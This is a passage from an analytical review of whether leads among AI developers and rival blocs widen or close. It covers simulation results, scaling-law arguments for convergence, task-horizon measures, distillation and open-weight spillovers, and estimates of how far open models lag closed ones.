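A longer head start doesn't make convergence noticeably rarer, because stability depends on the feedbacks, not the size of the initial lead. But when the feedbacks are unstable, they amplify a larger initial lead, so more runs reach the hundredfold mark.

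Parity can evidently be unstable in the strict sense and still change very little in two decades. In the middle group, where the runs count as diverging, the leader's income after twenty years is on average only 1.3 times the follower's. A six-month head start of middling strength would by itself make this ratio about 1.65 with fast capital, so some of these gaps may have been smaller at the end than near the beginning. Few runs finish between the two extremes, since lowering the threshold from a hundredfold to fiftyfold adds only about one percentage point to the share of runs above it.

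Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing technology. Another 80 reached it through the reinvestment loop, and two through the flywheel alone. In a summary of the report, Sytsma puts the median time to reach that gap at about 14.5 years without self-reinforcing technology and about 10 years with it, though some runs with it took only three.

The flywheel is rare in these results, even though its stability condition is easy to violate. If β and ρ are both 0.5, the middle of their ranges, their product is 0.25, while the product of λ_T and λ_D can't exceed 0.11 when both are negative. A shortage of hardware usually stops the flywheel. With λ_H at −0.2 in the earlier example where the gap doubled in seven years, the leader's hardware would keep up with its deployment only if μ were at least 0.15, which is above the top of its range. Sytsma reports that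 runs that start with a flywheel typically reach this limit and then depend on reinvestment.

### The weight of one assumption

The range for λ_T largely determines these percentages. Five eighths of the range from −0.30 to 0.50 is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had self-reinforcing technology, and within the chosen ranges parity is unstable in all of them. About 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500 or so, more than half of which converged. So if technology gaps tend to shrink by themselves, convergence is the likelier outcome in these simulations and extreme dominance is rare.

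Sytsma presents the results as a map of possible regimes, not a forecast, and doesn't claim that self-reinforcement is likely. The top of the range rests on an estimate that AI software improves fast enough to double effective compute every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. Automating AI research might make that growth four times as fast, which would add 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can. Multiplying 4.2 by a half and a quarter gives about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5.

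The quarter is an assumption about how much knowledge spreads, which is one of the main things in dispute. A second problem is that the calculation gives a difference in growth rates between a bloc with automated research and one without, whereas λ_T is multiplied by the existing gap. The two agree only when T is 1, meaning the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good. For a 10% lead, a λ_T of 0.5 widens the gap by only about 5% a year, far less than the calculation implies. For a tenfold lead, it widens the gap by more than twice as much as the calculation implies.

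Leads in AI may fade faster than even the bottom of the range, −0.30, implies. At that rate, a technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve. The bottom of the range comes from studies of how quickly research loses its value, typically put at 15% a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading and a following country and assumes that the spread of knowledge closes 10.6% of the remaining gap every month, which by itself would halve the gap in about six and a half months. The 10.6% is illustrative too, because Gan chose it to fit a scenario in which a follower six months behind would need a year to catch a leader that stopped completely.

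If λ_T really were about −1.28 a year, the reinvestment loop would be hard to start. With λ_H at −0.2 and the strongest learning by doing in the simulations, μ would have to exceed 0.11 for it to start, which is just above the top of μ's range.

### Intervening against a leader

Sytsma also asks what a follower could do in the runs that end in a hundredfold gap. In the main test, the follower starts acting when the leader's income reaches five times its own and continues until the twenty years end. It can choose between two packages of measures.

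Full-stack denial combines controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and construction. Its medium version cuts β and μ by 20%, makes the hardware brake 40% stronger, and lowers λ_T by 0.04 and λ_H by 0.02. Ecosystem containment uses technical standards, purchasing rules and platform restrictions to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. Its medium version cuts ρ by 20% and β by 10%, and lowers λ_D by 0.02. For both policies, the weak version changes the parameters by half as much as the medium version, and the strong version by one and a half times as much.

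This table gives the share of runs in which each package kept the gap below a hundredfold:

| Technology | Package | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing | Full-stack denial | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Self-reinforcing | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Not self-reinforcing | Full-stack denial | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Not self-reinforcing | Ecosystem containment | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

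When denial did not prevent the hundredfold gap, the strong version delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years when technology was self-reinforcing and 6.9 years when it was not.

Sytsma's explanation is that containment and most of the measures in denial act on deployment and hardware, while self-reinforcing technology would drive the blocs apart regardless. The size of the measures also matters, because strong denial lowers λ_T by 0.06 and so can end self-reinforcement only where λ_T started below 0.06, which is 12% of the positive part of the range. The measured success rate was close to that, at 11.5%. The match is partly a coincidence, because success meant keeping the gap below a hundredfold for twenty years, which is not the same as making parity stable. A policy that could lower λ_T by 0.3 would do much better, but the simulations can't show whether such a policy exists.

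The follower's chances also depend on when it acts. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevents a hundredfold gap about 25% of the time if it begins early, but that share falls quickly if the gap is already wider when denial begins. Without self-reinforcement, strong denial works about equally well across the early starting points, while weaker denial becomes less effective with delay. Sytsma concludes that early, weak measures work better than late, strong ones. The evidence for this is more mixed in runs without self-reinforcement, where going from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap raised the success rate from 30% to 93%, though those figures come from only about 80 runs.

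Sytsma did not simulate a transfer of compute, whether one-time or repeated, and none of these experiments resembles an equal allocation. A one-time transfer would reduce the hardware gap but leave every feedback unchanged. Denial and containment instead change the feedbacks, and do so for as long as the simulation runs. They are also hostile measures by one rival against another, whereas an allocation would need someone with authority over both.

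### Straight lines, and blocs instead of companies

The equations are linear, so a gap that grows at all keeps growing at the same percentage rate forever. Sytsma concedes that catch-up might instead get stronger as the gap widens, perhaps because a follower far behind has more to copy. In that case, a small gap would still grow where parity is unstable, but it would eventually level off at a very large size. The follower would still be shut out of anything that requires near-equality, but the hundredfold gaps in some runs would be partly a result of assuming linear equations.

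A finite gap can also arise in a linear model, if the leader's advantage doesn't depend on the gap. In a simple version of Gan's model, the leader advances at a constant speed ν, the follower's own research advances at a slower constant speed a, and the spread of knowledge closes a share δ of the gap each month. The gap settles at

(ν − a) / δ

If the leader's research adds two points a month more than the follower's, and 10.6% of the gap closes each month, the gap settles at about 19 points. In Sytsma's terms, this is a head start φ that never ends, combined with a negative λ_T. The leader stays ahead permanently, but the lead does not reinforce itself. If a shock widened the gap to 30 points, it would shrink back to about 19. In Gan's full model, research can also speed up as models improve, so the gap need not settle.

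The model is harder to apply to companies than to blocs. Sytsma assumes competitive markets, but notes that AI may instead concentrate in a few firms with the power to set prices. He also leaves out trade in goods and services between the blocs. AI companies hire each other's staff, buy chips from the same suppliers and sell to the same customers. Knowledge probably spreads faster between them than between rival countries, which would make λ_T more negative. But a company can reinvest a much larger share of its income than a country can, which would raise μ. These two differences have opposite effects on a lead, so the bloc results can't simply be scaled down to companies.

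*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models competition between AI developers. Each developer divides its spending among capabilities such as coding and mathematics, and wants its models to win comparisons with rivals' models. The gaps between developers close in the long run if further spending brings ever smaller improvements and if trailing developers make up at least a fixed share of their distance to the leader each period.

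They then examined LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between two models' answers. New models improved more in categories where their developer had been further from the best rival, by 4.8 points for each extra 10 points of distance. The relationship was clearly positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53%, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth shrank by 66%.

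Those figures suggest that λ_T has been negative between companies, at least on this measure. Raman and colleagues also found the strongest catch-up among the weakest models, which is some evidence that catch-up strengthens with distance. But ratings reflect only differences that voters notice, so models with similar ratings may still differ widely on long or difficult tasks. The model that Raman and colleagues use also leaves out the reinvestment loop, because winning brings developers no extra money to invest. Testing that loop would require data on how much of its added revenue each developer spends on compute, and how much that spending improves its models.

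## The case that gaps close without intervention

Gundlach and colleagues base their case for convergence on the possibility that a leading developer could put all its extra revenue into compute and still gain very little. The "meek" models in their paper's title are those made by developers with a small, fixed budget.

### A thousand dollars a year

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their prediction error, or loss, is low when they give the correct token a high probability. Gundlach and colleagues use a standard scaling law for the loss of a model trained with compute C:

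L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 reflects the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The other term is avoidable error, which falls by 30% with every tenfold increase in compute.

Suppose two developers each spend $1,000 in the first year, which buys about 10^20 operations. Their avoidable error is 1070 × 10^(−3.1), or 0.85. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. One developer keeps spending $1,000 a year, so its effective compute grows 3.92-fold annually. The other, the frontier developer, also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold annually.

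| Year | Frontier spending | Avoidable error, fixed budget | Avoidable error, frontier | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 15 | $196 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 19 |

At the gap's peak of 0.20, the frontier model typically gives the correct token about 22% more probability than the other model. By year 15, the difference is about 3%. Gundlach and colleagues date year 0 to 2017, so year 15 is 2032.

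The gap peaks because the frontier developer runs out of error to remove. Its avoidable error falls 34% a year, compared with 19% for the fixed-budget developer, but 34% of a small number is less than 19% of a large one. As continuous rates, these are 0.409 and 0.212, and setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time of the peak:

ln(0.409 / 0.212) / (0.409 − 0.212) ≈ 3.3 years

Gundlach and colleagues call this the inflection point, though it is the maximum. The starting budget affects the size of the gap but not when it peaks. If both developers started with $1 million, the gap would peak at about 0.07. The timing depends heavily on the exponent: an older scaling law uses 0.057 instead of 0.155, which moves the peak to about nine years by the same formula (the paper gives about ten).

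People who only want to run a model catch up faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that each year, a fixed budget per token can run a model that is effectively nine times larger. Since the compute needed to train a model well grows with the square of its size, the user's model improves as if its training compute had grown 81-fold, or 227-fold if better training algorithms are included. They acknowledge that the higher figure counts some progress twice, but even 81-fold is far above the frontier's 14-fold. These users therefore soon reach the frontier, as long as somebody offers the best models at a price they can afford.

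### Evidence from models on sale

Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens with the best model at any price on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. They used data from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares commercial models. The gap was widest in 2023–2024 and then narrowed quickly.

Cheap, capable models benefit customers, but they don't show that a developer with a small budget can build one. The company behind a cheap model may have spent heavily on training.

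Comparing models by size addresses the question more directly. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, so Gundlach and colleagues used the number of parameters (a model's adjustable weights) as a rough substitute. The results were inconclusive, but if anything the gap between small models and the best was constant or growing. Their theory predicts that the gap for models with 7 billion parameters will peak around 2027, so a gap still growing in 2025 is consistent with it, but also with permanent divergence. Parameter counts are available only for open models, and distillation or unusually long training can make a small model much better than its size suggests. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on the research, calls the data suggestive but sparse.

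### Measures with and without a ceiling

Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who made the original argument, later showed that its conclusion depends on how one measures performance. In the table above, the gap in error shrinks from 0.20 at the peak to 0.03 in year 15, but the ratio of the errors grows from 1.9 to 19. On a long task, where any mistake spoils the result, the fixed-budget model would fail about 19 times as often once failures were rare for both.

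The lag also grows, because the fixed-budget developer needs 1.93 years to make as much progress as the frontier developer makes in one. It reaches the frontier's year-5 level in about year 10 and the frontier's year-15 level in year 29.

Fogelson and colleagues prove results for any measure that rises smoothly with compute and never falls. The gap always vanishes on a bounded measure, but on an unbounded one it vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

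The double logarithm comes from exponential growth. After t years, the natural logarithms of the two developers' effective compute are 1.37t and 2.64t, plus the same constant. The difference between them grows forever, but their ratio approaches 1.93. Taking logarithms again turns the ratio into a difference, so the gap between the double logarithms approaches ln 1.93, or about 0.66. Anything that grows faster than the double logarithm of compute leaves a larger gap, and anything that grows more slowly lets the gap close.

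| How the measure grows with compute | Example | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a ceiling | Percentage of questions answered correctly | Vanishes |
| Square root of log log C | None in common use | Vanishes |
| log log C | None in common use | Settles at a constant |
| log C | Number of nines of reliability (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) | Grows steadily |
| Power of C | Playing strength in some games | Grows exponentially |

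Very few unbounded measures grow slowly enough with compute for gaps to close. Raising compute, C, from 10^20 to 10^40 operations increases log log C only from 3.8 to 4.5.

The rule for unbounded measures also requires that the measure's rate of growth relative to log log C eventually only rise or only fall. This excludes measures that rise in rare jumps, such as a skill that stays flat over a huge range of compute, climbs a step, and stays flat again. Its average growth could be slower than log log C, but the frontier developer would reach every step first, and a gap of a whole step would reopen each time.

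These results do not require compute to grow exponentially. If both developers' compute grew as a power of time, the same measures would still converge, but later.

Chess skill can be measured against a fixed opponent or against a rival that is also improving. In the Bradley–Terry model, a player of strength A beats a player of strength B with probability A/(A + B), ignoring draws. Suppose a human champion has strength 1, a cheap engine 100 and an expensive engine 10,000. The cheap engine beats the champion in 99.0% of games and the expensive engine in 99.99%, but the expensive engine wins 99% of the games between the two engines. If both engines become ten times stronger, the gap between their win rates against the champion shrinks from about one percentage point to about a tenth of one, while the expensive engine still beats the cheap one 99% of the time.

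Playing strength may have a limit if a game has a perfect strategy that good players can approach. Gundlach and colleagues mention research suggesting that returns diminish near perfect play. Such a limit is harder for a developer to reach against opponents in business or cyber defence than in a board game.

### Long tasks and tasks of fixed length

Task horizon is the most important example for AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the term for the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. METR, the research organisation that published the paper, estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and growth since 2024 may have been faster.

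*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) explains why horizons can grow quickly while scores on short questions barely move. If a task takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^n. For a 50% chance of success, n is therefore ln 0.5 / ln p. Take two models again, one of which makes half as many mistakes as the other:

| Accuracy per step | Gap in accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Gap in steps |
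|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 95% | 5 points | 7 and 14 | 7 |
| 99% and 99.5% | 0.5 points | 69 and 138 | 69 |
| 99.9% and 99.95% | 0.05 points | 693 and 1,386 | 693 |

Each time the accuracy gap shrinks tenfold, the gap in task length grows tenfold. The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that mistakes are independent, and that a single mistake fails the task. A model would do better than the formula predicts if it corrected its mistakes, and worse if an early mistake made later ones more likely.

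There is some direct evidence that horizons grow as a power of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. Fogelson and colleagues caution that some results of this kind rely on horizons inferred from benchmark scores.

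They also published the constants for a comparison that starts when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The frontier horizon doubles every seven months, while a fixed-budget developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed. These constants give the following figures:

| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Frontier success on 4-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success on 4-hour tasks |
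|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |
| 15 | 5.4 million hours | 1,750 hours | 100% | 99.5% |

Fogelson and colleagues describe their estimates as stylised, and the last row should not be read literally. It does show that two models can be practically equal at four-hour tasks even when one can complete tasks thousands of times longer than the other can.

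Similar reasoning applies to developers who have access to the same model but spend different amounts running it. Fogelson and colleagues report that when a model can make many attempts at a problem and check which one works, its success rate often fits the form ln(success) = a × k^b, where k is the number of attempts and both constants are negative. If a were −2 and b were −0.5, one attempt would succeed 14% of the time, a hundred attempts 82%, and ten thousand attempts 98%. Spending a hundred times more would then add 68 percentage points over a rival who makes one attempt, but only 16 over a rival who makes a hundred. Extra inference has so far also brought sharply diminishing returns on METR's task horizon, although that measure has no ceiling in principle. Unequal budgets may therefore matter less when developers have equal access to a model than when they have equal access to chips.

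### Who reaches a new level, and when

Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, which brings more developers up to a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which takes the largest investors to new levels. Which effect matters more depends on the level of performance that useful capabilities require.

If AI stops becoming more useful above a certain level of performance, the access effect closes the gap. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so leaders in that field have had little left to gain and smaller developers have caught up. Usefulness can also stop rising before a model reaches its technical ceiling. For example, a voice-controlled device that needs only a fixed list of commands gets no better when its model learns rare words. But Pilz and colleagues cite research suggesting that most AI applications are still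 far from their technical ceilings.

If AI instead becomes useful only when it crosses certain capability thresholds, large investors benefit first. When a gain in efficiency makes a new capability possible, they may be the only ones who can use it, and they face little or no competition until costs fall further. Smaller companies may have to specialise, as some did by building models that were weaker than GPT-4 overall but better at finance or role-playing.

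*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass fixed and moving thresholds of training compute. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and two with more than 10^26. The median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above the lower threshold and 81 above the higher one. But the paper forecasts that the number of new models each year within a factor of ten of the largest training run will stay at about 14 to 16.

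The access and performance effects would lead us to expect this contrast, but it also partly reflects the method. Kumar and Manning assume that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023, which helps keep the number of models near the frontier steady. The forecast range is also wide, from 6 to 35 models, and several of them could come from one company.

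### When progress is only partly shared

The convergence result relies on the fixed-budget developer getting the same yearly improvements in hardware and algorithms as the frontier developer. But frontier companies can keep methods secret or design their own chips, and even a public method can help large developers more than small ones.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares LSTMs, a kind of neural network common before 2017, with transformers, the basis of current language models, training both at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating from such results, the paper estimates that algorithms improved efficiency about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 for developers at the frontier, but perhaps only 20-fold for someone training with 10^16 operations. That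 is about 2.1-fold a year at the frontier and 1.3-fold at the small scale.

The earlier $1,000 example can show how much this matters. Suppose that the frontier developer's effective compute still grows 14-fold a year, but the other developer gets less of the progress:

| Yearly growth of the fixed-budget developer's effective compute | Peak gap | Time of peak | Gap in year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
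| 3.92-fold (all progress) | 0.20 | 3.3 years | 0.03 |
| 1.82-fold (hardware, and algorithms at 1.3-fold) | 0.43 | 4.7 years | 0.21 |
| 1.4-fold (hardware only) | 0.55 | 5.8 years | 0.39 |
| None | No peak | Never | 0.85 |

In the second row, the gap in year 15 is as large as the peak in the original calculation. This row probably exaggerates the handicap, because $1,000 bought 10,000 times the compute assumed in the small-scale estimate. The frontier estimate is also uncertain, since the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

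Fogelson and colleagues point out that bounded measures still converge eventually even if shared progress is slow, as long as it doesn't stop. That is correct for every row except the last. But "eventually" could mean that a gap nearly disappears in 15 years or that it takes several decades to become small, so most of the practical question is how much progress spreads.

### Training beyond human text

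The scaling law also assumes that models keep learning to predict the same body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues explain convergence partly by arguing that this task requires a limited number of abilities, and that those left to learn become rarer and more specialised as models grow. They are unsure whether the argument holds when developers train models by trial and error or on data the models generate themselves. Such training can teach skills that human text does not contain, and the fixed floor of 1.7 does not measure how far those skills can improve.

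Models with nearly equal loss can also differ greatly in ability. Very little text consists of elementary arithmetic, so a model that learns the rules of arithmetic may improve its average loss only slightly, yet be far more useful to someone who needs sums done correctly. Nearly equal loss is therefore weaker evidence of nearly equal capability, even for models trained entirely on human text.

### A budget renewed every year

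A fixed budget in this argument means $1,000 every year, which the developer spends on hardware time to train a new model with that year's hardware and algorithms. If the developer received $1,000 only once and never trained again, its avoidable error would stay at 0.85 while the frontier's fell towards zero.

So even convergence without intervention requires someone to keep funding the developer that is behind. A profitable company can fund itself, and its spending doesn't have to keep pace with the frontier developer's. But a developer that loses its customers while the gap is wide may not have the money to hold its spending constant. The equations don't include this possibility, because neither developer's spending depends on how well its model performs.

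The frontier developer's budget would have to reach $196 billion for a single model by year 15, and Fogelson and colleagues note that exponential spending can continue only if revenue keeps pace. If customers care mainly about performance on bounded measures, they have little reason to pay for the last 0.03 of improvement, so the developer may stop increasing its spending and the gap in compute may shrink as well. If customers want models that can do ever longer tasks, revenue may cover the spending.

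The gap in prediction error shrinks almost entirely because of shared progress, so it matters little when the frontier developer stops increasing its budget. If it froze its budget after year 5, the gap in year 15 would be 0.02 instead of 0.03.

### Rewards that depend on rank

Convergence helps a follower only if it can earn nearly as much as the leader by being nearly as good. Pilz and colleagues give three fields where a marginal advantage may let the leader keep winning. A trading firm with slightly faster software can take a profit before its rivals do, a law firm has to beat the other side's argument, and entertainment companies compete for a limited amount of attention.

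Fogelson and colleagues add that chance can weaken this effect. If the better model wins only somewhat more often, the follower still earns a share, which approaches half as the models become equally likely to win. The follower is safest when customers can't easily tell which model is better.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate how many tokens of text an ideal observer would need to identify the better of two models with 95% confidence. The answer is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. In the $1,000 example, that is 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak, 79 in year 15 (a short paragraph), and about 1,800 in year 30 (a few pages). Real customers are much worse judges than an ideal observer, who sees the exact probability that each model gives to every token. But a government or large company that awards a valuable contract can afford thousands of tests, and could probably still tell which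 model was better long after ordinary users had stopped noticing a difference.

The follower's rank also affects its budget. If a small advantage wins the leader most of the revenue, the follower may be unable to pay for next year's training, even though its models are getting closer to the frontier.

### The years before convergence

Developers who start equal must move apart before they can converge. In the $1,000 example, the gap in error is at least half its maximum from late in the first year until early in the tenth. With the older exponent of 0.057, that period would run from about year 2 to year 25. With the constants from Fogelson and colleagues, the gap on four-hour tasks peaks at 47 percentage points, nearly five years after the two developers start equal.

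Gundlach and colleagues see this period as a "governance window", when regulators can focus on a few large developers and those developers can learn to make powerful models safe before everyone has them. They also warn that small groups could use the same years to accumulate power and influence. A developer that signs long chip contracts or wins most of the large customers then could keep those advantages even after rivals' models are just as good.

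## Whether followers get the leaders' advances

The developer with $1,000 a year keeps improving because it gets the same improvements in chips and algorithms as the frontier developer. In Sytsma's simulations, leads mostly keep growing when the leader keeps part of its technical progress to itself. Which case better describes AI companies depends on how much each company's progress spills over to the others.

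An advance can reach rivals through published research, staff who change employers, open weights or distillation. But it narrows the gap only if followers gain more from it than leaders do, as Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on companies with about a tenth as much compute as frontier companies.

### How advances spread

Rivals can copy a published method, and sometimes they only need to learn that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later. Epoch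 AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations and, more speculatively, that training o1 took 4 × 10^25.

Copying still takes time. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. Followers also seem to do much of the research themselves. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, spend far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy everything they needed. Leaders also read their rivals' papers, so they too can learn from published research.

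Some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, taking their knowledge with them. But others move from smaller companies and universities to the leaders, which pay more. Ho estimates early-career salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for purchasing power.

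When a developer releases a model's weights openly, others get a finished model that they can modify. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026 version) cites Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, as counting more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone in August 2026. But the most capable models are usually closed, so open weights mainly spread followers' advances, and the leaders can use these open models too.

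Distillation favours followers most clearly, and it can work with fairly little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude models. Results depend on the student model's size and the kind of test. DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models, including one with 7 billion parameters, about a fifth of the number R1 uses for each token. That model scored 93% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97%, but only 49% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, against R1's 72%.

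From this and similar evidence, which he calls patchy, Ho guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, but not tenfold. If it cuts the need to a third, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as if it had three tenths. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the gap would shrink from about 17 months of compute growth to nine. A distilled model may do worse in ordinary use than on the tests its developer had in mind, and a follower probably still has to train its model by trial and error to match the leader's reasoning.

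### Attempts to keep advances in

Some developers restricted these channels in 2025 and 2026. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but in April 2026 it released its new model Muse Spark only through its own applications and an API. Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed releases. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Google has made similar complaints. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor prompted Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 times to find out how it works.

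Distillation is hard to stop while a model is on sale. If MiniMax did collect 100 billion tokens, a filter that blocked 95% of them would still have let through 5 billion, more than it takes to distil R1. A developer can prevent distillation more reliably by keeping its best model to itself or selling it only to selected customers.

Other companies became more open over the same period. OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, though it kept its flagship models closed. After DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, the Chinese company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Meta reportedly plans to offer open versions of its new models eventually.

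Xu and colleagues explain such differences as business strategy. In their economic model, a developer chooses a price and a degree of openness, knowing that a rival will arrive later. Openness attracts companies that build products on the developer's AI, but it also gives them material they can reuse with the rival's. If those companies gain little experience that is useful only with the developer's AI, keeping them would cost too much, so the developer shares everything and charges a high price until they leave. When that experience matters more, the developer can hope to keep them and becomes more secretive. When it matters a great deal, the companies are likely to stay anyway, and the developer becomes more open again, though not completely. If this explanation is right, developers will be most secretive when they could keep their customers but might easily lose them.

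### How much is secret

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate what developers share from what they keep. Thompson is also one of the authors of the "meek models" argument for convergence. The study covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing. Because the scores have a ceiling, the study converts each score y into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), and then fits the equation

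log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect is the same for all models released at about the same time, so it captures progress that everyone shares. The developer effect is the same for all of one company's models and captures its "secret sauce", such as better data, fine-tuning or engineering. The remainder is specific to each model.

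Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so an effect of size e is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(e/0.79). Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, shared progress added 0.69, equivalent to 7.5 times the compute. Developer effects are measured relative to small developers. Microsoft and Nvidia have the largest, at about 1.41 each, so they needed about 1/61 as much compute as a typical small developer to get the same score.

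At the frontier, compute grew about 5,000-fold over the same period. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. The equation divides the improvement as follows, with the last column converted by the same formula:

| Source of improvement | Change in log-odds | Equivalent change in compute |
|---|---|---|
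| More compute | +2.9 | × 5,000 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | × 7.5 |
| Developer effect (OpenAI instead of Meta) | +0.3 | × 2.2 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | ÷ 45 |
| Total | +2.5 | × 1,800 |

The 61-fold difference supports the view that developers will drift apart. If methods spread quickly and completely, developers working at the same time would need similar amounts of compute for the same score. Every major developer in the study also did better than the small ones for a given amount of compute, although in some cases the advantage could have been due to chance.

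OpenAI's advantage over Meta was worth about as much as doubling compute. That is small next to the 5,000-fold growth in compute, so the advantage matters less at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute. For developers who start with equal compute, a rival's secret method is therefore less dangerous than a rival's larger budget. But a developer that fell far behind in compute couldn't expect better methods to make up the difference.

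The 61-fold figure is also a poor guide to differences among the companies that compete for first place. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain to distinguish from those for small developers. Taken at face value, the estimates for these three and Google differ by a factor of 2.2 at most. The spread among the four is about 6.6-fold when the study uses only the larger models of major developers. Two models from one company can differ even more. A company's models at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, so it doesn't get the same benefit from its knowledge in every model.

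Some of the measured developer effect may itself be spillover. The study calculates compute from a model's own size and training data, which leaves out the compute that went into any teacher model. A model distilled from a teacher therefore looks very efficient, and Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible sources of the effect.

Secret methods matter more for models that use little compute than for the best models. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and company-specific methods contributed about as much to the fall as shared progress did. So a developer below the frontier can't assume it will get all of its rivals' compute savings.

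The study's most surprising result for convergence, found in its regression table, is that all the shared progress came between the first and second periods. The estimate for the third period (0.69) is no higher than for the second (0.70). Sharing may have slowed in 2024, but the estimates are too rough to confirm this, and the mix of models also changed. Developers rarely disclose the compute behind their best models, so the figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate. The main findings hold when such estimates are excluded. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which now lead the field. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

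### How far behind open models are

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on all the channels combined, and on what the followers invent and spend themselves. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, they took the best open model and found the most recent date when no closed model was significantly better. An open model therefore counts as level with a closed one even if it scores slightly lower, as long as the difference is within the margin of error. If the open model has to score higher, the average lag is six months.

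The open models were also 8 points behind on the index. Epoch AI found separately that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an 8-point rise takes about seven months. Four months is thus the most favourable of three reasonable answers from the same index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, made with the more lenient test, was three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

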